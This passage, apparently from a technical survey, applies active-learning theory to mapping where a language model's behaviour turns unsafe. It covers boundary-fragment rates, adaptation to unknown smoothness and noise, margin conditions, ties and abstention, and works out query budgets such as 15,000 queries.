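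*Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, an earlier paper by Castro, Willett and Nowak, describes the case of a jump and α = 1 as a reduction in dimension. It reports that the squared error of an estimated two-level function falls as n^(−1/(d−1)) for the best active method and n^(−1/d) for the best passive one, so active querying improves the rate as much as removing one dimension would. The improvement is large in two dimensions, from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1), but small in ten, from n^(−1/10) to n^(−1/9).

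These figures are a reason to use several small maps instead of one large one. If ten two-dimensional maps, one for each subject, get 1,500 queries each, the rate for α = 1 and κ = 2 gives an error of about 0.09 on each, compared with 0.42 for a single map with ten coordinates. The small maps cover less, because they include only two coordinates and the subject, but the evaluator can locate the boundaries they contain.

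A method can have low excess risk and still locate the boundary poorly. With ten coordinates and α = 1, raising κ from 1 to 3 increases the boundary error at 15,000 queries from 0.34 to 0.48, but reduces the excess risk from 0.34 to 0.11. The flatter crossing makes the boundary harder to find, but it also makes mistakes near the boundary add less to the excess risk, and the second effect is stronger when ρ is above 2. An evaluator who reports only excess risk could therefore present a very inaccurate boundary as a good result.

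### What the boundary-fragment model assumes

All these rates assume a single boundary that each vertical line crosses exactly once. That assumption is doubtful for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3-8B, whose maps show alternating bands of safer and less safe behaviour. Castro and colleagues call the family "very restrictive and impractical for most applications". The lower bounds depend less on the assumption than the method does, because a method that must handle other shapes as well as fragments needs at least as many queries as one that handles only fragments.

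The evaluator also has to know which coordinate to search along. Suppose the model turns unsafe when the indirection u falls below 0.5, regardless of the authority v. The boundary is then vertical, and every vertical search line is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With 25 such lines, the estimated boundary jumps from the bottom of the map to the top somewhere between two neighbouring lines. The misplaced strip is at most 0.04 wide, so the excess risk may be small, but the vertical error within it is 1. Searching along u instead would find the boundary with a few horizontal lines. An evaluator can first use a small part of the budget on a coarse grid to see in which direction the answers change.

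Finally, the evaluator must be able to query any point, at least approximately. The prompts used to search one vertical line don't need exactly the same u, because the method already allows for the boundary's movement across a cell. In the plan with 25 lines, values of u within about 0.02 of the line add no more error than the staircase does. That is still hard to achieve if the scorer's own errors are about 0.05, and with ten coordinates the evaluator has to hold nine of them steady at once.

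A fixed pool of prompts can remove most of the advantage of active querying. Castro and Nowak point out that a very large pool works well if it covers the whole map, since some prompt will lie close to any chosen point. Without that coverage, the loss can be severe even for the simplest boundaries. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare querying anywhere with choosing from a pool, for straight boundaries in two dimensions and answers without noise. To misjudge at most a share ε of inputs, whatever their distribution, an evaluator needs about ln(1/ε) queries when free to query anywhere, but about 1/ε when limited to a pool, which is no better than a passive evaluator. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 7 queries compared with 1,000.

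The reason for this gap is geometric. If a pool has 1,000 prompts arranged in a circle on the map, at most one of them unsafe, a straight boundary can separate any single prompt from the rest. Each safe answer therefore rules out only the prompt queried, and the evaluator may have to query nearly all of them. An evaluator who can write new prompts can search much faster. A straight line that divides a square leaves at least one corner on each side, so querying the four corners shows whether a boundary crosses the square. Two bisections along the edges then find where it enters and leaves.

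### When few inputs lie near the boundary

The comparison of active and passive rates so far assumes that inputs are spread evenly, or at least that no part of the map is nearly empty. If most real inputs are clearly harmless or clearly harmful, they may leave a gap around the boundary. García and Petersen (2025), in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, study how such a gap affects passive learning when answers contain no noise. They assume that the share of inputs within distance s of the boundary is at most of order s^γ. Inputs spread evenly over the map have γ = 1, and a larger γ means fewer inputs near the boundary.

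For boundaries with α up to 1 and γ at least α, García and Petersen prove that the share of inputs a passive method misjudges cannot in general fall faster than

n^(−γ/(γ+d−1)).

For α = 1 and γ of at least 1, an existing method reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. For much rougher boundaries, the best known method is considerably slower, so the true rate for them is still unknown. As γ grows, the rate approaches 1/n in any number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, α = 1 and 15,000 queries, the formula gives an error of 0.38 for γ = 1 and 0.008 for γ = 9.

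A gap between the classes improves prediction accuracy because mistakes near the boundary then affect few inputs, but it doesn't help the evaluator locate the boundary. As García and Petersen note, if the gap contains no inputs, many boundaries are equally valid. The evaluator can then make excellent predictions for ordinary inputs without knowing where in the gap the boundary lies. That isn't enough to guarantee that a region is safe, because a user can deliberately write a prompt that falls in the gap.

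Noise makes the gap more valuable to an active evaluator than to a passive one. Locatelli and colleagues derive rates for both when few inputs lie near the boundary. With two coordinates, α = 1, κ = 2 and γ = 3, excess risk falls at best as n^(−2/3) for a passive evaluator who draws prompts from ordinary inputs, and as n^(−4/3) for an active one, ignoring logarithms. With evenly spread inputs (γ = 1), the rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−2/3), so the gap increases the active evaluator's advantage considerably. If the gap is completely empty, the active evaluator's map has no avoidable errors, with high probability, once its boundary error is smaller than the gap.

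Much of this advantage comes from writing prompts inside the gap, which doesn't require active querying. Queries there are the most informative about the boundary's position, but ordinary inputs rarely fall there. A passive evaluator who wrote prompts evenly across the map would have a boundary error of order n^(−1/4) and, with γ = 3, an excess risk of order 1/n. These exponents are halfway between those of the other two evaluators. So if ordinary users' prompts rarely fall near the boundary, an evaluator should write prompts near it even when the test setup allows only one batch of queries.

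It is unclear how large the gap is for prompts. García and Petersen consider such gaps almost universal in practice, but their examples are image collections. The gap is wide between some pairs of classes in handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and narrower in a more varied set of photographs. Prompts may be less cleanly separated, since Pan and colleagues found harmless prompts close to the border with harmful ones. However, they were looking for such prompts, so their collection does not show how common these are among ordinary inputs.

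García and Petersen also show that how much extra coordinates increase the error depends on which boundaries the evaluator has to allow for. The Hölder condition with α = 1 limits only steepness, so it permits a separate bump in every cell of a ten-dimensional grid. If the boundary must also be convex, meaning that it curves in only one direction, their lower bound has (d − 1)/2 in place of d − 1. The improvement is larger for Barron functions, whose oscillations have limited total strength, with faster oscillations counting for more. A passive method without noise can learn these boundaries with an error of order n^(−γ/(γ+2)), up to a logarithm, in any number of dimensions. With ten coordinates, 15,000 queries and γ = 1, that is 0.04 instead of 0.38, before constants and the logarithm. The Hölder figures for ten coordinates describe the worst boundary that the condition allows. A real model's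 boundary may be much easier to map, but existing measurements on language models are too coarse to show whether their boundaries are this regular.

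## Adapting to unknown smoothness and noise

Castro and Nowak's grid method reaches the best possible rate only if the evaluator knows the smoothness α and the noise exponent κ, and nobody testing a language model knows either. Locatelli (2021), in *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning*, identifies at least three steps that depend on them: the number of lines depends on both, the search along each line depends on κ, and the curve through the crossings depends on α. About a decade after Castro and Nowak's manuscript, Locatelli and colleagues found the first method for boundary fragments that reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without requiring α or κ. With 15,000 queries, those factors are large enough to make the published version unusable.

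### What a wrong guess costs

An evaluator who guesses α and κ wrongly will search too many lines or too few. The table shows the effect on the example map when 15,000 queries are allocated using the wrong values. The search error is how far the estimated crossing on a line can be from the true one, and the drift is how far the boundary can move between neighbouring lines. The figures come from the rates and omit constants and logarithms.

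| True values | Plan made for | Lines × queries per line | Search error | Drift | Best achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, κ = 2 | α = 1, κ = 2 | 25 × 600 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| α = 1, κ = 2 | α = 1/2, κ = 2 | 122 × 123 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| α = 1, κ = 2 | α = 2, κ = 2 | 7 × 2,143 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| α = 1, κ = 3 | α = 1, κ = 2 | 25 × 600 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| α = 1, κ = 1 | α = 1, κ = 2 | 25 × 600 | almost 0 | 0.04 | 0.00007 |

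Guessing too low a smoothness roughly doubles the error, but the error is 0.09, as the evaluator expects. Guessing too high is more dangerous, because the evaluator expects an error of 0.02 and gets 0.14. The answers to the queries don't reveal this larger error, since each of the seven searches locates the boundary very precisely along its own line and the error lies between the lines, where no queries were made.

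Misjudging κ in either direction wastes queries. If the crossing is flatter than expected, the searches run out of queries before they are precise enough. If the crossing is a jump, the searches finish almost at once, and the evaluator could have searched thousands of lines instead of 25.

Estimating α from the answers doesn't work in general, because a boundary that looks smooth on 25 lines may still have a bump between two of them. According to Locatelli, Minsker (2012) avoided this problem in a related setting by assuming that the unknown function is as rough as α allows at every scale, so that α can be estimated from the function's roughness at coarse scales. Locatelli calls that assumption "rather unnatural".

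### Earlier methods

On a single line there is no α, and researchers had already solved the problem of unknown κ. One solution, the A² algorithm by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, keeps every candidate crossing that the answers have not ruled out and queries only points that the remaining candidates would label differently.

Wang (2011), in *Smoothness, Disagreement Coefficient, and the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, studied how well this idea extends to whole boundaries, which depends on the disagreement coefficient θ(ε). For each r, the disagreement region contains every input where the best map differs from at least one candidate map that disagrees with it on at most a share r of the inputs. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r ≥ ε, of the region's share of the inputs divided by r. If it is small, ruling out bad candidates quickly shrinks the region that still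 needs queries. Smoothness helps because two smooth boundaries that are close on average must be close everywhere, so the disagreement region is a narrow strip. With ρ = (d − 1)/α as before, Wang proved that θ(ε) grows no faster than (1/ε)^(ρ/(1+ρ)).

Together with a formula for the number of queries that Wang quotes from Koltchinskii (2010), this makes the excess risk fall as

n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−2+ρ/(1+ρ))).

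The best active rate has the same form without the last term in the denominator. With two coordinates, α = 2 and κ = 2, the exponent is 0.71, compared with 0.80 for the best active method and 0.57 for the best passive one. That is more than half of the possible gain over passive learning. However, the analysis requires α to be larger than d − 1, which excludes the running example with α = 1. The list of candidates also fixes α in advance. Wang describes A² as computationally expensive, partly because it has to track every surviving candidate.

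Yan and colleagues handle an unknown κ by letting the evaluator choose a target error ε instead of a budget. If α is known, the target determines the width of the cells, ε^(1/α), and each line search runs until it is precise enough, so the number of queries is not set in advance. For a target of 0.04 with α = 1, the rates give about 16,000 queries if κ = 2 and about 10 million if κ = 3. With κ = 3, each of the 25 lines takes about 400,000 queries, so an evaluator with a budget of 15,000 would run out before finishing the first. The evaluator still has to know κ to choose a target achievable within a fixed budget.

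### Refining the grid until the budget runs out

Locatelli and colleagues begin by assuming that the evaluator knows α but not κ. Instead of fixing the number of lines in advance, the evaluator starts with a coarse grid and keeps refining it. For α up to 1, the procedure is as follows:

1. At level l, divide each of the first d − 1 coordinates into 2^l cells and place a search line at every grid point, including the edges.
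2. Run the three-point search on every line to a precision of λ·2^(−lα).
3. If any budget remains, move on to level l + 1. When the budget runs out, return to the last level on which every search finished.
4. Draw the estimated boundary from that level's crossings and leave a strip on either side of it unlabelled, the abstention band. Label everything above the band unsafe and everything below it safe.

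On the example map with α = 1 and λ = 1, level 1 has three lines and a precision of 1/2, level 2 has five lines and a precision of 1/4, and level 3 has nine lines and a precision of 1/8.

The precision in step 2 is the most that the boundary can drift across one cell, so it depends on the cell width, α and λ, but not on κ. The noise affects only how long each search takes. Sharp crossings make the searches cheap and leave queries for more levels, while flat crossings use up the budget early. Without constants and logarithms, level l costs

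2^(l(d−1)) · 2^(2lα(κ−1)) = 2^(l(2α(κ−1)+d−1))

queries. On the example map with α = 1 and κ = 2, this is 8^l, so 15,000 queries complete four levels and end with cells 0.06 wide. An evaluator who knew κ would have chosen 0.04. With κ = 3 the same instructions complete two levels, with cells 0.25 wide instead of the ideal 0.15. With κ = 1 they complete twelve levels, with cells 0.0002 wide instead of 0.00007.

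The coarse levels waste few queries, because each level needs many more than the one before. With κ = 2, all the earlier levels together use a seventh as many queries as the last completed one. The unfinished level can waste far more, up to seven eighths of the budget if the queries run out just before it ends. But finishing it would only have halved the width of the cells, so the final error is still within a constant factor of the best.

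Two sources of error determine the width of the abstention band. Each estimated crossing is off by at most b = λ·2^(−lα), and the boundary shifts by at most another b across a cell, so for α up to 1 the true boundary lies within 2b of the estimate. Locatelli and colleagues leave 4b on either side, which also covers the polynomial fits they use for α above 1, where b includes a further factor because the fit can magnify errors in the crossings. With high probability, every label outside the band is right. Castro and Nowak's method labels the whole map, including points so close to the estimated boundary that their labels may well be wrong.

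### Rising guesses of the smoothness

To deal with an unknown α, the evaluator splits the budget equally among a series of guesses and runs the procedure once for each guess, from lowest to highest. A later run may label points that earlier runs left unlabeled but may never change a label. Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe (2017), in *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning*, had already used this strategy for an unsafe probability that varies smoothly across the map. *Nonparametric adaptive active learning under local smoothness condition* (2021) concerns the same setting under a more general smoothness condition.

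The strategy works because the smoothness conditions are nested. Distances on the map are at most 1, so |u − u′| is never larger than |u − u′|^(1/2), and a boundary that satisfies the condition with α = 1 also satisfies it with α = 1/2. If the guess for α is too low, the boundary still satisfies the condition, so the run labels points correctly, but it queries too many lines and leaves a wide band unlabelled. If the guess is too high, the boundary doesn't satisfy the condition, and the run may label points wrongly. By then, the runs with lower guesses have labelled everything outside a band around the true boundary, so wrong labels can only fall in the part of that band that is still unlabelled.

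The following example uses invented numbers and three guesses on one vertical line. The true crossing is at v = 0.60 and the true smoothness is α = 1.

| Guess | Estimate and band | The run's own labels | Labels on the map afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1/2 | 0.55 ± 0.20 | safe below 0.35, unsafe above 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.75 still open |
| α = 1 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | safe below 0.56, unsafe above 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.68 still open |
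| α = 2 | 0.48 ± 0.02 | safe below 0.46, unsafe above 0.50 | safe below 0.56, unsafe above |

The run with α = 2 uses few lines, misses a peak in the boundary between two of them, and puts the crossing much too low. It would label everything from 0.50 upwards unsafe, but the points up to 0.56 already have safe labels and keep them. The final estimate is 0.56, an error of 0.04. If the evaluator had reversed the order of the runs, everything from 0.50 upwards would have kept the label "unsafe", and the error would have been 0.10. If the true smoothness had been 2, the last run would have been as reliable as the others and would have narrowed the open strip from 0.12 to 0.04.

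Locatelli and colleagues place the final boundary at the lowest point labelled unsafe, so any points still undecided at the end count as safe. An evaluator who wants to promise that a region is safe should instead place the boundary at the top of the region labelled safe, so that undecided points count as unsafe. Guesses that were too high can still leave false labels inside the band, and the finished map doesn't show which guesses those were, so the accuracy achieved remains unknown.

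### The theorem and its inputs

The full method uses L² guesses, where L is the natural logarithm of n rounded down. The guesses are 1/L, 2/L and so on up to L. If the true α lies in that range, Locatelli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the largest vertical error is at most

C · λ^((d−1)/(2α(κ−1)+d−1)) · (log³(n/δ)/n)^(α/(2α(κ−1)+d−1)),

where C does not depend on n, δ or λ. The exponent of n is the one that Castro and Nowak obtained for known α and κ. Since no method can beat that rate even with full knowledge of both, nothing remains to be gained here except logarithmic factors and constants.

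Two of the three logarithms come from dividing the budget among L² runs, and the third comes from the confidence margins in the line searches. The guesses are closely spaced to limit the loss when the true α falls between two of them, as it usually will. The guess just below α is then too low by at most 1/L, which lowers the exponent slightly. Since n^(1/ln n) = e for every n, this increases the error on a two-dimensional map by a factor of at most about e. With a fixed spacing, that factor would grow with the budget.

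The evaluator still has to supply λ, the limit on the boundary's steepness. Locatelli points out that an upper bound is enough, since a boundary that satisfies the condition with one λ also satisfies it with any larger one. For large n, setting λ to ln n adds only one more logarithmic factor. For 15,000 queries that means λ = 9.6, which about doubles the error on the example map when α = 1 and κ = 2. If λ is too low, every run relies on a false assumption, even those with the lowest guesses for α, so no correct labels are in place to limit the damage. The method also assumes that the evaluator knows which coordinate to search along and that each line crosses the boundary once.

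### The method with 15,000 queries

For n = 15,000, L is 9. The method therefore makes 81 runs of about 185 queries each. With two coordinates, α = 1, κ = 2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound before its constant is

(12.6³/15,000)^(1/3) ≈ 0.51,

compared with 0.04 for the bare rate. The logarithmic factor is about 2,000, so 15,000 queries count for as much in this bound as seven or eight do in the bare rate. The bound reaches 0.04 only at about 160 million queries. The constant C is also large. With c = 0.5 in the noise condition, the proof gives a value of about 650, so the full bound is hundreds of times the height of the map.

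Proofs in this field tend to exaggerate constants, so the procedure itself is worth checking. Even if the model and the judge never give a wrong answer, the published stopping rule requires at least 120 answers at each of three points, or 360 queries, for the first halving on any line, because the rule has to allow for 81 runs and many lines. A run has only 185 queries, so no run would halve a single interval, and the method would return a map with no labels. By the same arithmetic, labelling points on both sides of a flat boundary halfway up the map would take about 11 million queries, even with error-free answers.

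Dropping the guesses and giving the whole budget to one run with α = 1 doesn't solve the problem. In the line search worked through earlier, where η had a slope of 2.5, the first two halvings took 1,530 queries. If every line is like that one, the nine lines of level 3 need nearly 14,000 queries, on top of the 2,100 for level 2. The run ends with five crossings, each located to within 0.25, and an abstention band that covers the whole map. At this budget, the confidence margins are therefore as much of an obstacle as the 81-way split.

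Adaptation adds only logarithmic factors to the bounds, but these are negligible only for very large budgets. Any positive power of n eventually outgrows log³(n), yet at n = 15,000 the logarithmic factor is still 13% of n. It is hard to say how far the method would beat its bounds in practice, because Locatelli and colleagues report no experiments, and Locatelli's dissertation simulates several other methods but not this one.

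### Cheaper versions

Locatelli suggests several ways to save queries and expects them to help greatly, though they leave the rate unchanged. One is to let later runs reuse the labels from earlier runs and query only points that no earlier run has labelled. In the published method, each run uses its own query answers and has its own share of the permitted failure probability. If runs share labels, a wrong label can mislead later runs as well as making its own part of the map wrong. The correctness argument still holds, because it is already limited to the case in which every run with a low enough guess is right. But the evaluator loses the simple accounting in which each run is a separate experiment with a fixed budget.

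The same idea works between the levels of a single run. Once one level has produced a band, the searches on the next level can start inside it instead of on the whole line. This saves the early halvings, which use a large share of the queries when η jumps at the boundary. With κ = 2, the last halvings use most of the queries, so the saving is small.

Locatelli also recommends replacing the confidence margins with tighter ones designed for yes-or-no answers. The proof still holds if the new margins, like the old ones, account for repeated checking.

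Using fewer guesses gives the largest saving. The next table compares four plans for the example map with κ = 2 and 15,000 queries. The errors are again calculated from the rates and include no constants or logarithms except those from dividing the budget.

| Plan | Error if α = 1/2 | Error if α = 1 | Error if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, guess 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One run, guess 1 | no guarantee | 0.04 | 0.04 |
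| Three runs, guesses 1/2, 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| All 81 runs | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The full set of guesses does worse than a single run with α = 1/2 in every column. Even for a boundary with α = 2, where adaptation should help, the full method starts to do better than a single run with α = 1 only at around 10²⁰ queries.

Using three guesses is a more reasonable compromise. They are too far apart for the theorem to apply, so a boundary with α = 0.9 gets only the error of the guess of 1/2, about 0.12, instead of the 0.06 that a guess of 0.9 would give. They also don't protect against boundaries rougher than the lowest guess. But an evaluator who cannot rule out α = 1/2 gets an error of 0.06 instead of 0.09 if the boundary turns out to have α = 1.

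An evaluator who is confident that the boundary has no stretch steeper than some known λ should skip the guesses and spend the whole budget on α = 1. Adaptation could at most reduce the error from 0.04 to 0.02, for a boundary with α = 2, and even three guesses achieve only half of that reduction. Because the confidence margins remain a problem, the evaluator will probably also have to replace the three-point search with simple repetition at each midpoint and accept the assumptions about η that repetition requires. The earlier ten-line plan has an error of about 0.1, which is less precise than the rates suggest, but it produces a usable map from 15,000 queries.

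## Unsafe regions of any shape, and when active querying stops helping

GPT-OSS-20B's map alternates between safer and less safe bands, so it doesn't fit the assumption that everything above one curve is unsafe. Another branch of the theory allows any number of unsafe regions of any shape. It puts no condition on the boundary and instead requires the unsafe probability η itself to vary smoothly across the map:

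|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ λ·|x − x′|^α for every pair x, x′.

Here α and λ describe η, whereas for boundary fragments they described the curve g. With α = 1 and λ = 1, if η is 0.9 at one point, it is at least 0.8 everywhere within a distance of 0.1, so queries at that point also give information about nearby points. In *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning*, Locatelli and colleagues note that neither assumption implies the other. η can be smooth even when the boundary is complicated, and it can be erratic on either side of a smooth boundary.

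### The margin exponent

For boundary fragments, the noise exponent κ described how quickly η moves away from 1/2 with vertical distance from the curve. Without a single curve, the theory instead counts the inputs that are close calls. The margin exponent β is defined by the condition that, for every Δ > 0,

the share of inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ Δ is at most C·Δ^β.

Suppose η crosses 1/2 with a slope of 2.5 on every vertical line of the example map. Then η is within 0.1 of 1/2 in a strip 0.08 high, which holds 8% of evenly spread inputs, and within 0.05 of 1/2 in a strip that holds 4%. Halving the distance Δ from 1/2 halves the share of inputs, so β = 1, and a larger β would mean fewer inputs with η near 1/2.

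For a boundary fragment with evenly spread inputs, β follows from κ. If |η − 1/2| is at least c times the distance to the power κ − 1, then a point with η within Δ of 1/2 lies within (Δ/c)^(1/(κ−1)) of the boundary. The share of such points is proportional to that distance, so

β = 1/(κ − 1).

A steady slope (κ = 2) gives β = 1, and a flatter crossing (κ = 3) gives β = 1/2. As κ approaches 1, β grows without limit.

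Smoothness limits how large β can be. If η is continuous, it must pass through values near 1/2 to cross the boundary, so some inputs next to the boundary are always close calls. When the boundary runs through evenly spread inputs, αβ is therefore at most 1 for α up to 1, and β is at most 1 for larger α. β can exceed these limits only if inputs are scarce near the boundary or η touches 1/2 without crossing it.

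### Labelling easy cells and splitting hard ones

Minsker (2011), in *Plug-in Approach to Active Learning*, gave the first active method for this setting (the journal version appeared in 2012). It draws a confidence band around an estimate of η and sends further queries only to places where the band still includes 1/2. Locatelli and colleagues use the same idea in a simpler form. For α up to 1, their procedure is as follows:

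1. Divide each coordinate in half, which gives four cells on the example map.
2. Query the centre of each cell until the sampling error is about as small as b, the most that η can vary across the cell.
3. If the share of unsafe answers differs from 1/2 by more than 4b, give the whole cell the majority's label and stop querying it.
4. Otherwise, divide the cell in half along each coordinate and return to step 2 with the smaller cells.

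The search ends when the remaining budget is too small for the next round. Locatelli and colleagues then label the undecided cells safe, but labelling them unsafe is more cautious, as it is with boundary fragments.

The rate follows from counting cells. In a cell with sides of length r, η varies by about r^α, and measuring η that precisely takes about r^(−2α) queries. Only cells where η is within about r^α of 1/2 are still undecided. They hold a share r^(αβ) of the inputs, so there are about r^(αβ−d) of them. The total is

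n = r^(−2α) · r^(αβ−d) = r^(−(2α+d−αβ)).

Any mistakes occur in undecided cells, where each wrong label adds at most about r^α to the chance of error. The excess risk is therefore about r^α · r^(αβ), or r^(α(β+1)). Substituting for r, and including the case of α above 1, gives the active rate

n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+[d−min(α,1)β]₊)),

where the subscript + means that a negative value counts as zero. A passive evaluator has to query all r^(−d) cells with the same precision, so β drops out of the denominator, and the rate is

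n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+d)).

Both rates omit logarithmic factors and require nearly uniform inputs. This means that every cell containing any inputs holds at least a fixed fraction of what it would hold if the inputs were spread evenly. The table shows the rates at 15,000 queries, with constants also left out.

| d | α | β | Excess risk, active | Excess risk, passive | Active queries that match a million passive ones |
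|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 178,000 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 139,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 316,000 |

The first row describes the running example. Its rates, n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/2), are the same as for a boundary fragment with α = 1 and κ = 2, so allowing several unsafe regions doesn't slow the rate here, although it may increase the constant. The condition β = 1 already excludes very jagged boundaries, because a jagged boundary has more inputs close to it.

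Locatelli and colleagues note that the active rate hardly depends on d when αβ is close to d. An evaluator cannot expect this when the boundary runs through evenly spread inputs, because αβ is then at most 1 and active querying reduces d in the denominator by at most one. It is more realistic to hope that prompts lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space. Locatelli and colleagues say that their results extend to this case, with the surface's dimension in place of d. If prompts in a 768-dimensional embedding lay on a five-dimensional surface, the row for d = 5 would apply.

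For α up to 1 and αβ up to d, Minsker proved that no active method can beat the active rate. Locatelli and colleagues restate this result with 2α in the numerator of the exponent, where Minsker's original has α(β+1) in the notation used here. The two versions agree only when β = 1, and for β above 1 the restated one would contradict their own upper bound, so it must be a misprint. For α above 1, Locatelli and colleagues prove a matching lower bound only for β = 1.

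### Uneven inputs

Without the assumption of nearly uniform inputs, the best active rate is n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+d)), and the best passive rate is n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+d+αβ)). With α = β = 1 on the example map, the active rate is 0.008 and the passive rate is 0.021 at 15,000 queries. The passive evaluator does worse because ordinary inputs may rarely fall near the boundary.

However, "passive" in this comparison means drawing prompts at random from ordinary inputs. An evaluator who writes prompts on an even grid, without looking at any answers, can estimate η everywhere to within about n^(−α/(2α+d)). Only inputs whose η is within that distance of 1/2 can then get wrong labels, and multiplying their share by the estimation error gives the active rate. When inputs are uneven, the improvement in the worst-case rate therefore comes entirely from being free to write prompts anywhere, not from using earlier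 answers to choose queries.

### What 15,000 queries can do

Locatelli and colleagues' method doesn't need α or β. Like their method for boundary fragments, it runs the procedure once for each of a series of increasing guesses of α and never overwrites a label. This removes the need for an extra condition in Minsker's analysis, that η's typical deviation from its cell averages is comparable to its largest. But the method makes ⌊ln n⌋³ runs, which for n = 15,000 means 729 runs of about 20 queries each. With δ = 0.05, the first round of four cells takes at least 23 queries, so no run finishes it.

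A single run with α = 1 and λ = 1 also fails. The margin 4b stays above 1/2 until the cells have sides of 1/16, so no cell can get a label before then, however clear its answers are. At that size there are 256 cells, and each needs about 720 queries, which makes about 185,000 in total.

*Nonparametric adaptive active learning under local smoothness condition* reduces the number of runs to log₂(1/ε) for a target accuracy ε, which is about four for ε = 0.05. The number of runs is then no longer an obstacle, but the formula for the maximum number of answers the method may use to settle one point contains a constant of at least seven million.

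A rough version of cell refinement does work with 15,000 queries. Suppose that η rises from 0 at v = 0.4 to 1 at v = 0.8, as in earlier examples. The evaluator divides the map into 256 cells and tests 20 new prompts in each, using 5,120 queries. It labels cells with at most four unsafe answers "safe" and those with at least 16 "unsafe". About 64 cells remain, and the evaluator divides the rest of the budget evenly among them, which adds 154 queries to each. Each of these cells then has 174 answers instead of the 59 it would have if all 256 cells got equal shares, and the standard error of its measured rate falls from 0.065 to 0.038.

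This plan lacks the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't assume that each vertical line crosses the boundary only once. It can find several separate regions as long as each is at least about as wide as a cell (0.06).

### When the unsafe probability equals the threshold

The active rates above assume that practically no inputs have η exactly equal to 1/2. The margin condition implies this, because its limit C·Δ^β shrinks to zero with Δ. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022), in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, studied a slightly weaker condition that permits such ties:

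the share of inputs with 0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ Δ is at most C·Δ^β.

Kpotufe and colleagues prove that once ties (points where η = 1/2) are allowed, no active method can beat the passive rate by more than a constant factor, at least for nearly uniform inputs, α up to 1 and αβ up to d. This holds even though the best passive rate is the same with or without ties, and neither verdict adds excess risk at a tie because both are wrong half the time.

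The proof uses a map in which most cells are ties, where η is exactly 1/2, and a few contain a small bump, where η is slightly above or below 1/2. With the example map's α = β = 1 and a budget of 15,000 queries, this map has about 122 cells, ignoring constants. Each cell has a 9% chance of containing a bump, which moves η about 0.09 away from 1/2. Only the roughly 11 cells with bumps affect the excess risk, and an evaluator who knew which they were could use more than 1,300 queries on each. But distinguishing a bump from a tie takes around 120 answers, which is about what each cell gets when the budget is divided evenly. Finding the bumps therefore uses up the queries the evaluator hoped to concentrate on them.

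Cell refinement has the same difficulty, because it cannot label a tied cell and so keeps splitting it. With α = 1 in two dimensions, each round of splitting turns every tied cell into four and needs four times as many queries in each, so a tied region takes sixteen times as many queries as in the previous round. An ordinary boundary takes only eight times as many, because the number of cells along it doubles. After enough rounds, almost all the queries go to tied regions.

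Exact ties are unlikely in a real model, but near-ties have the same effect at realistic budgets. If η is 0.48 across a wide region, reducing the margin of error to 0.02 takes about 2,400 answers in one place. Mixing subjects can easily produce such a region. In the earlier example where half the requests become unsafe at v = 0.3 and the other half at v = 0.7, η is 1/2 across 40% of the map. The rough plan would leave about 100 cells undecided there and use nearly 10,000 queries on them without reaching a reliable classification.

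Lowering the threshold moves the problem to a different region. An evaluator looking for the boundary η = 0.01 will waste queries wherever the model fails about 1% of the time, which may be a large part of a well-trained model's input space.

Some advantage survives when ties are limited to part of the map. Let ε₀ be the share of tied inputs and β′ the margin exponent of the remaining inputs. For αβ′ up to d, Kpotufe and colleagues show that, up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most

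(ε₀/n)^(α(β+1)/(2α+d)) + n^(−α(β′+1)/(2α+d−αβ′)).

The first term is the passive error with a budget of n/ε₀ instead of n, because an active evaluator quickly labels the clear areas and can use nearly all its queries on the tied ones. With 15,000 queries and every exponent equal to 1, ties covering 5% of inputs give a total of 0.0035, compared with 0.008 for a passive evaluator. Ties covering 40% give 0.0068, which leaves little of the advantage. At this budget, the first term exceeds the second once ties cover about 4% of inputs, and at larger budgets a smaller share is enough.

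### Leaving points undecided

A region where the model is unsafe about half the time is an important finding in itself, and an evaluator has little reason to force a label of safe or unsafe there. In *Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention*, Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) allow a third label, "undecided", which carries a fixed penalty a, less than 1/2, while a wrong label carries a penalty of 1. The best map then labels a point safe when η, the probability that the model is unsafe there, is below a, unsafe when η is above 1 − a, and undecided in between.

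Their method stops querying a cell once the confidence interval for η lies entirely within one of these three ranges. With a = 0.3, a few dozen answers are usually enough to classify a tied cell as undecided, because the interval only has to fit between 0.3 and 0.7. On the map with mixed subjects, the method would produce a safe band, an undecided band and an unsafe band. Both edges of the undecided band would be easy to find, because η jumps there. A developer would also learn more from this map than from a single line placed arbitrarily in the middle.

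But the map now has two boundaries, at η = a and η = 1 − a, and the margin condition must hold at both. If η is close to 0.3 over a wide region, the evaluator has the same problem as before. Shekhar and colleagues' worst-case rate over all input distributions, n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+d)), is no faster than the active rate without abstention. Their basic method also needs α and λ. A version that estimates how much η varies within each cell requires a further assumption about η.

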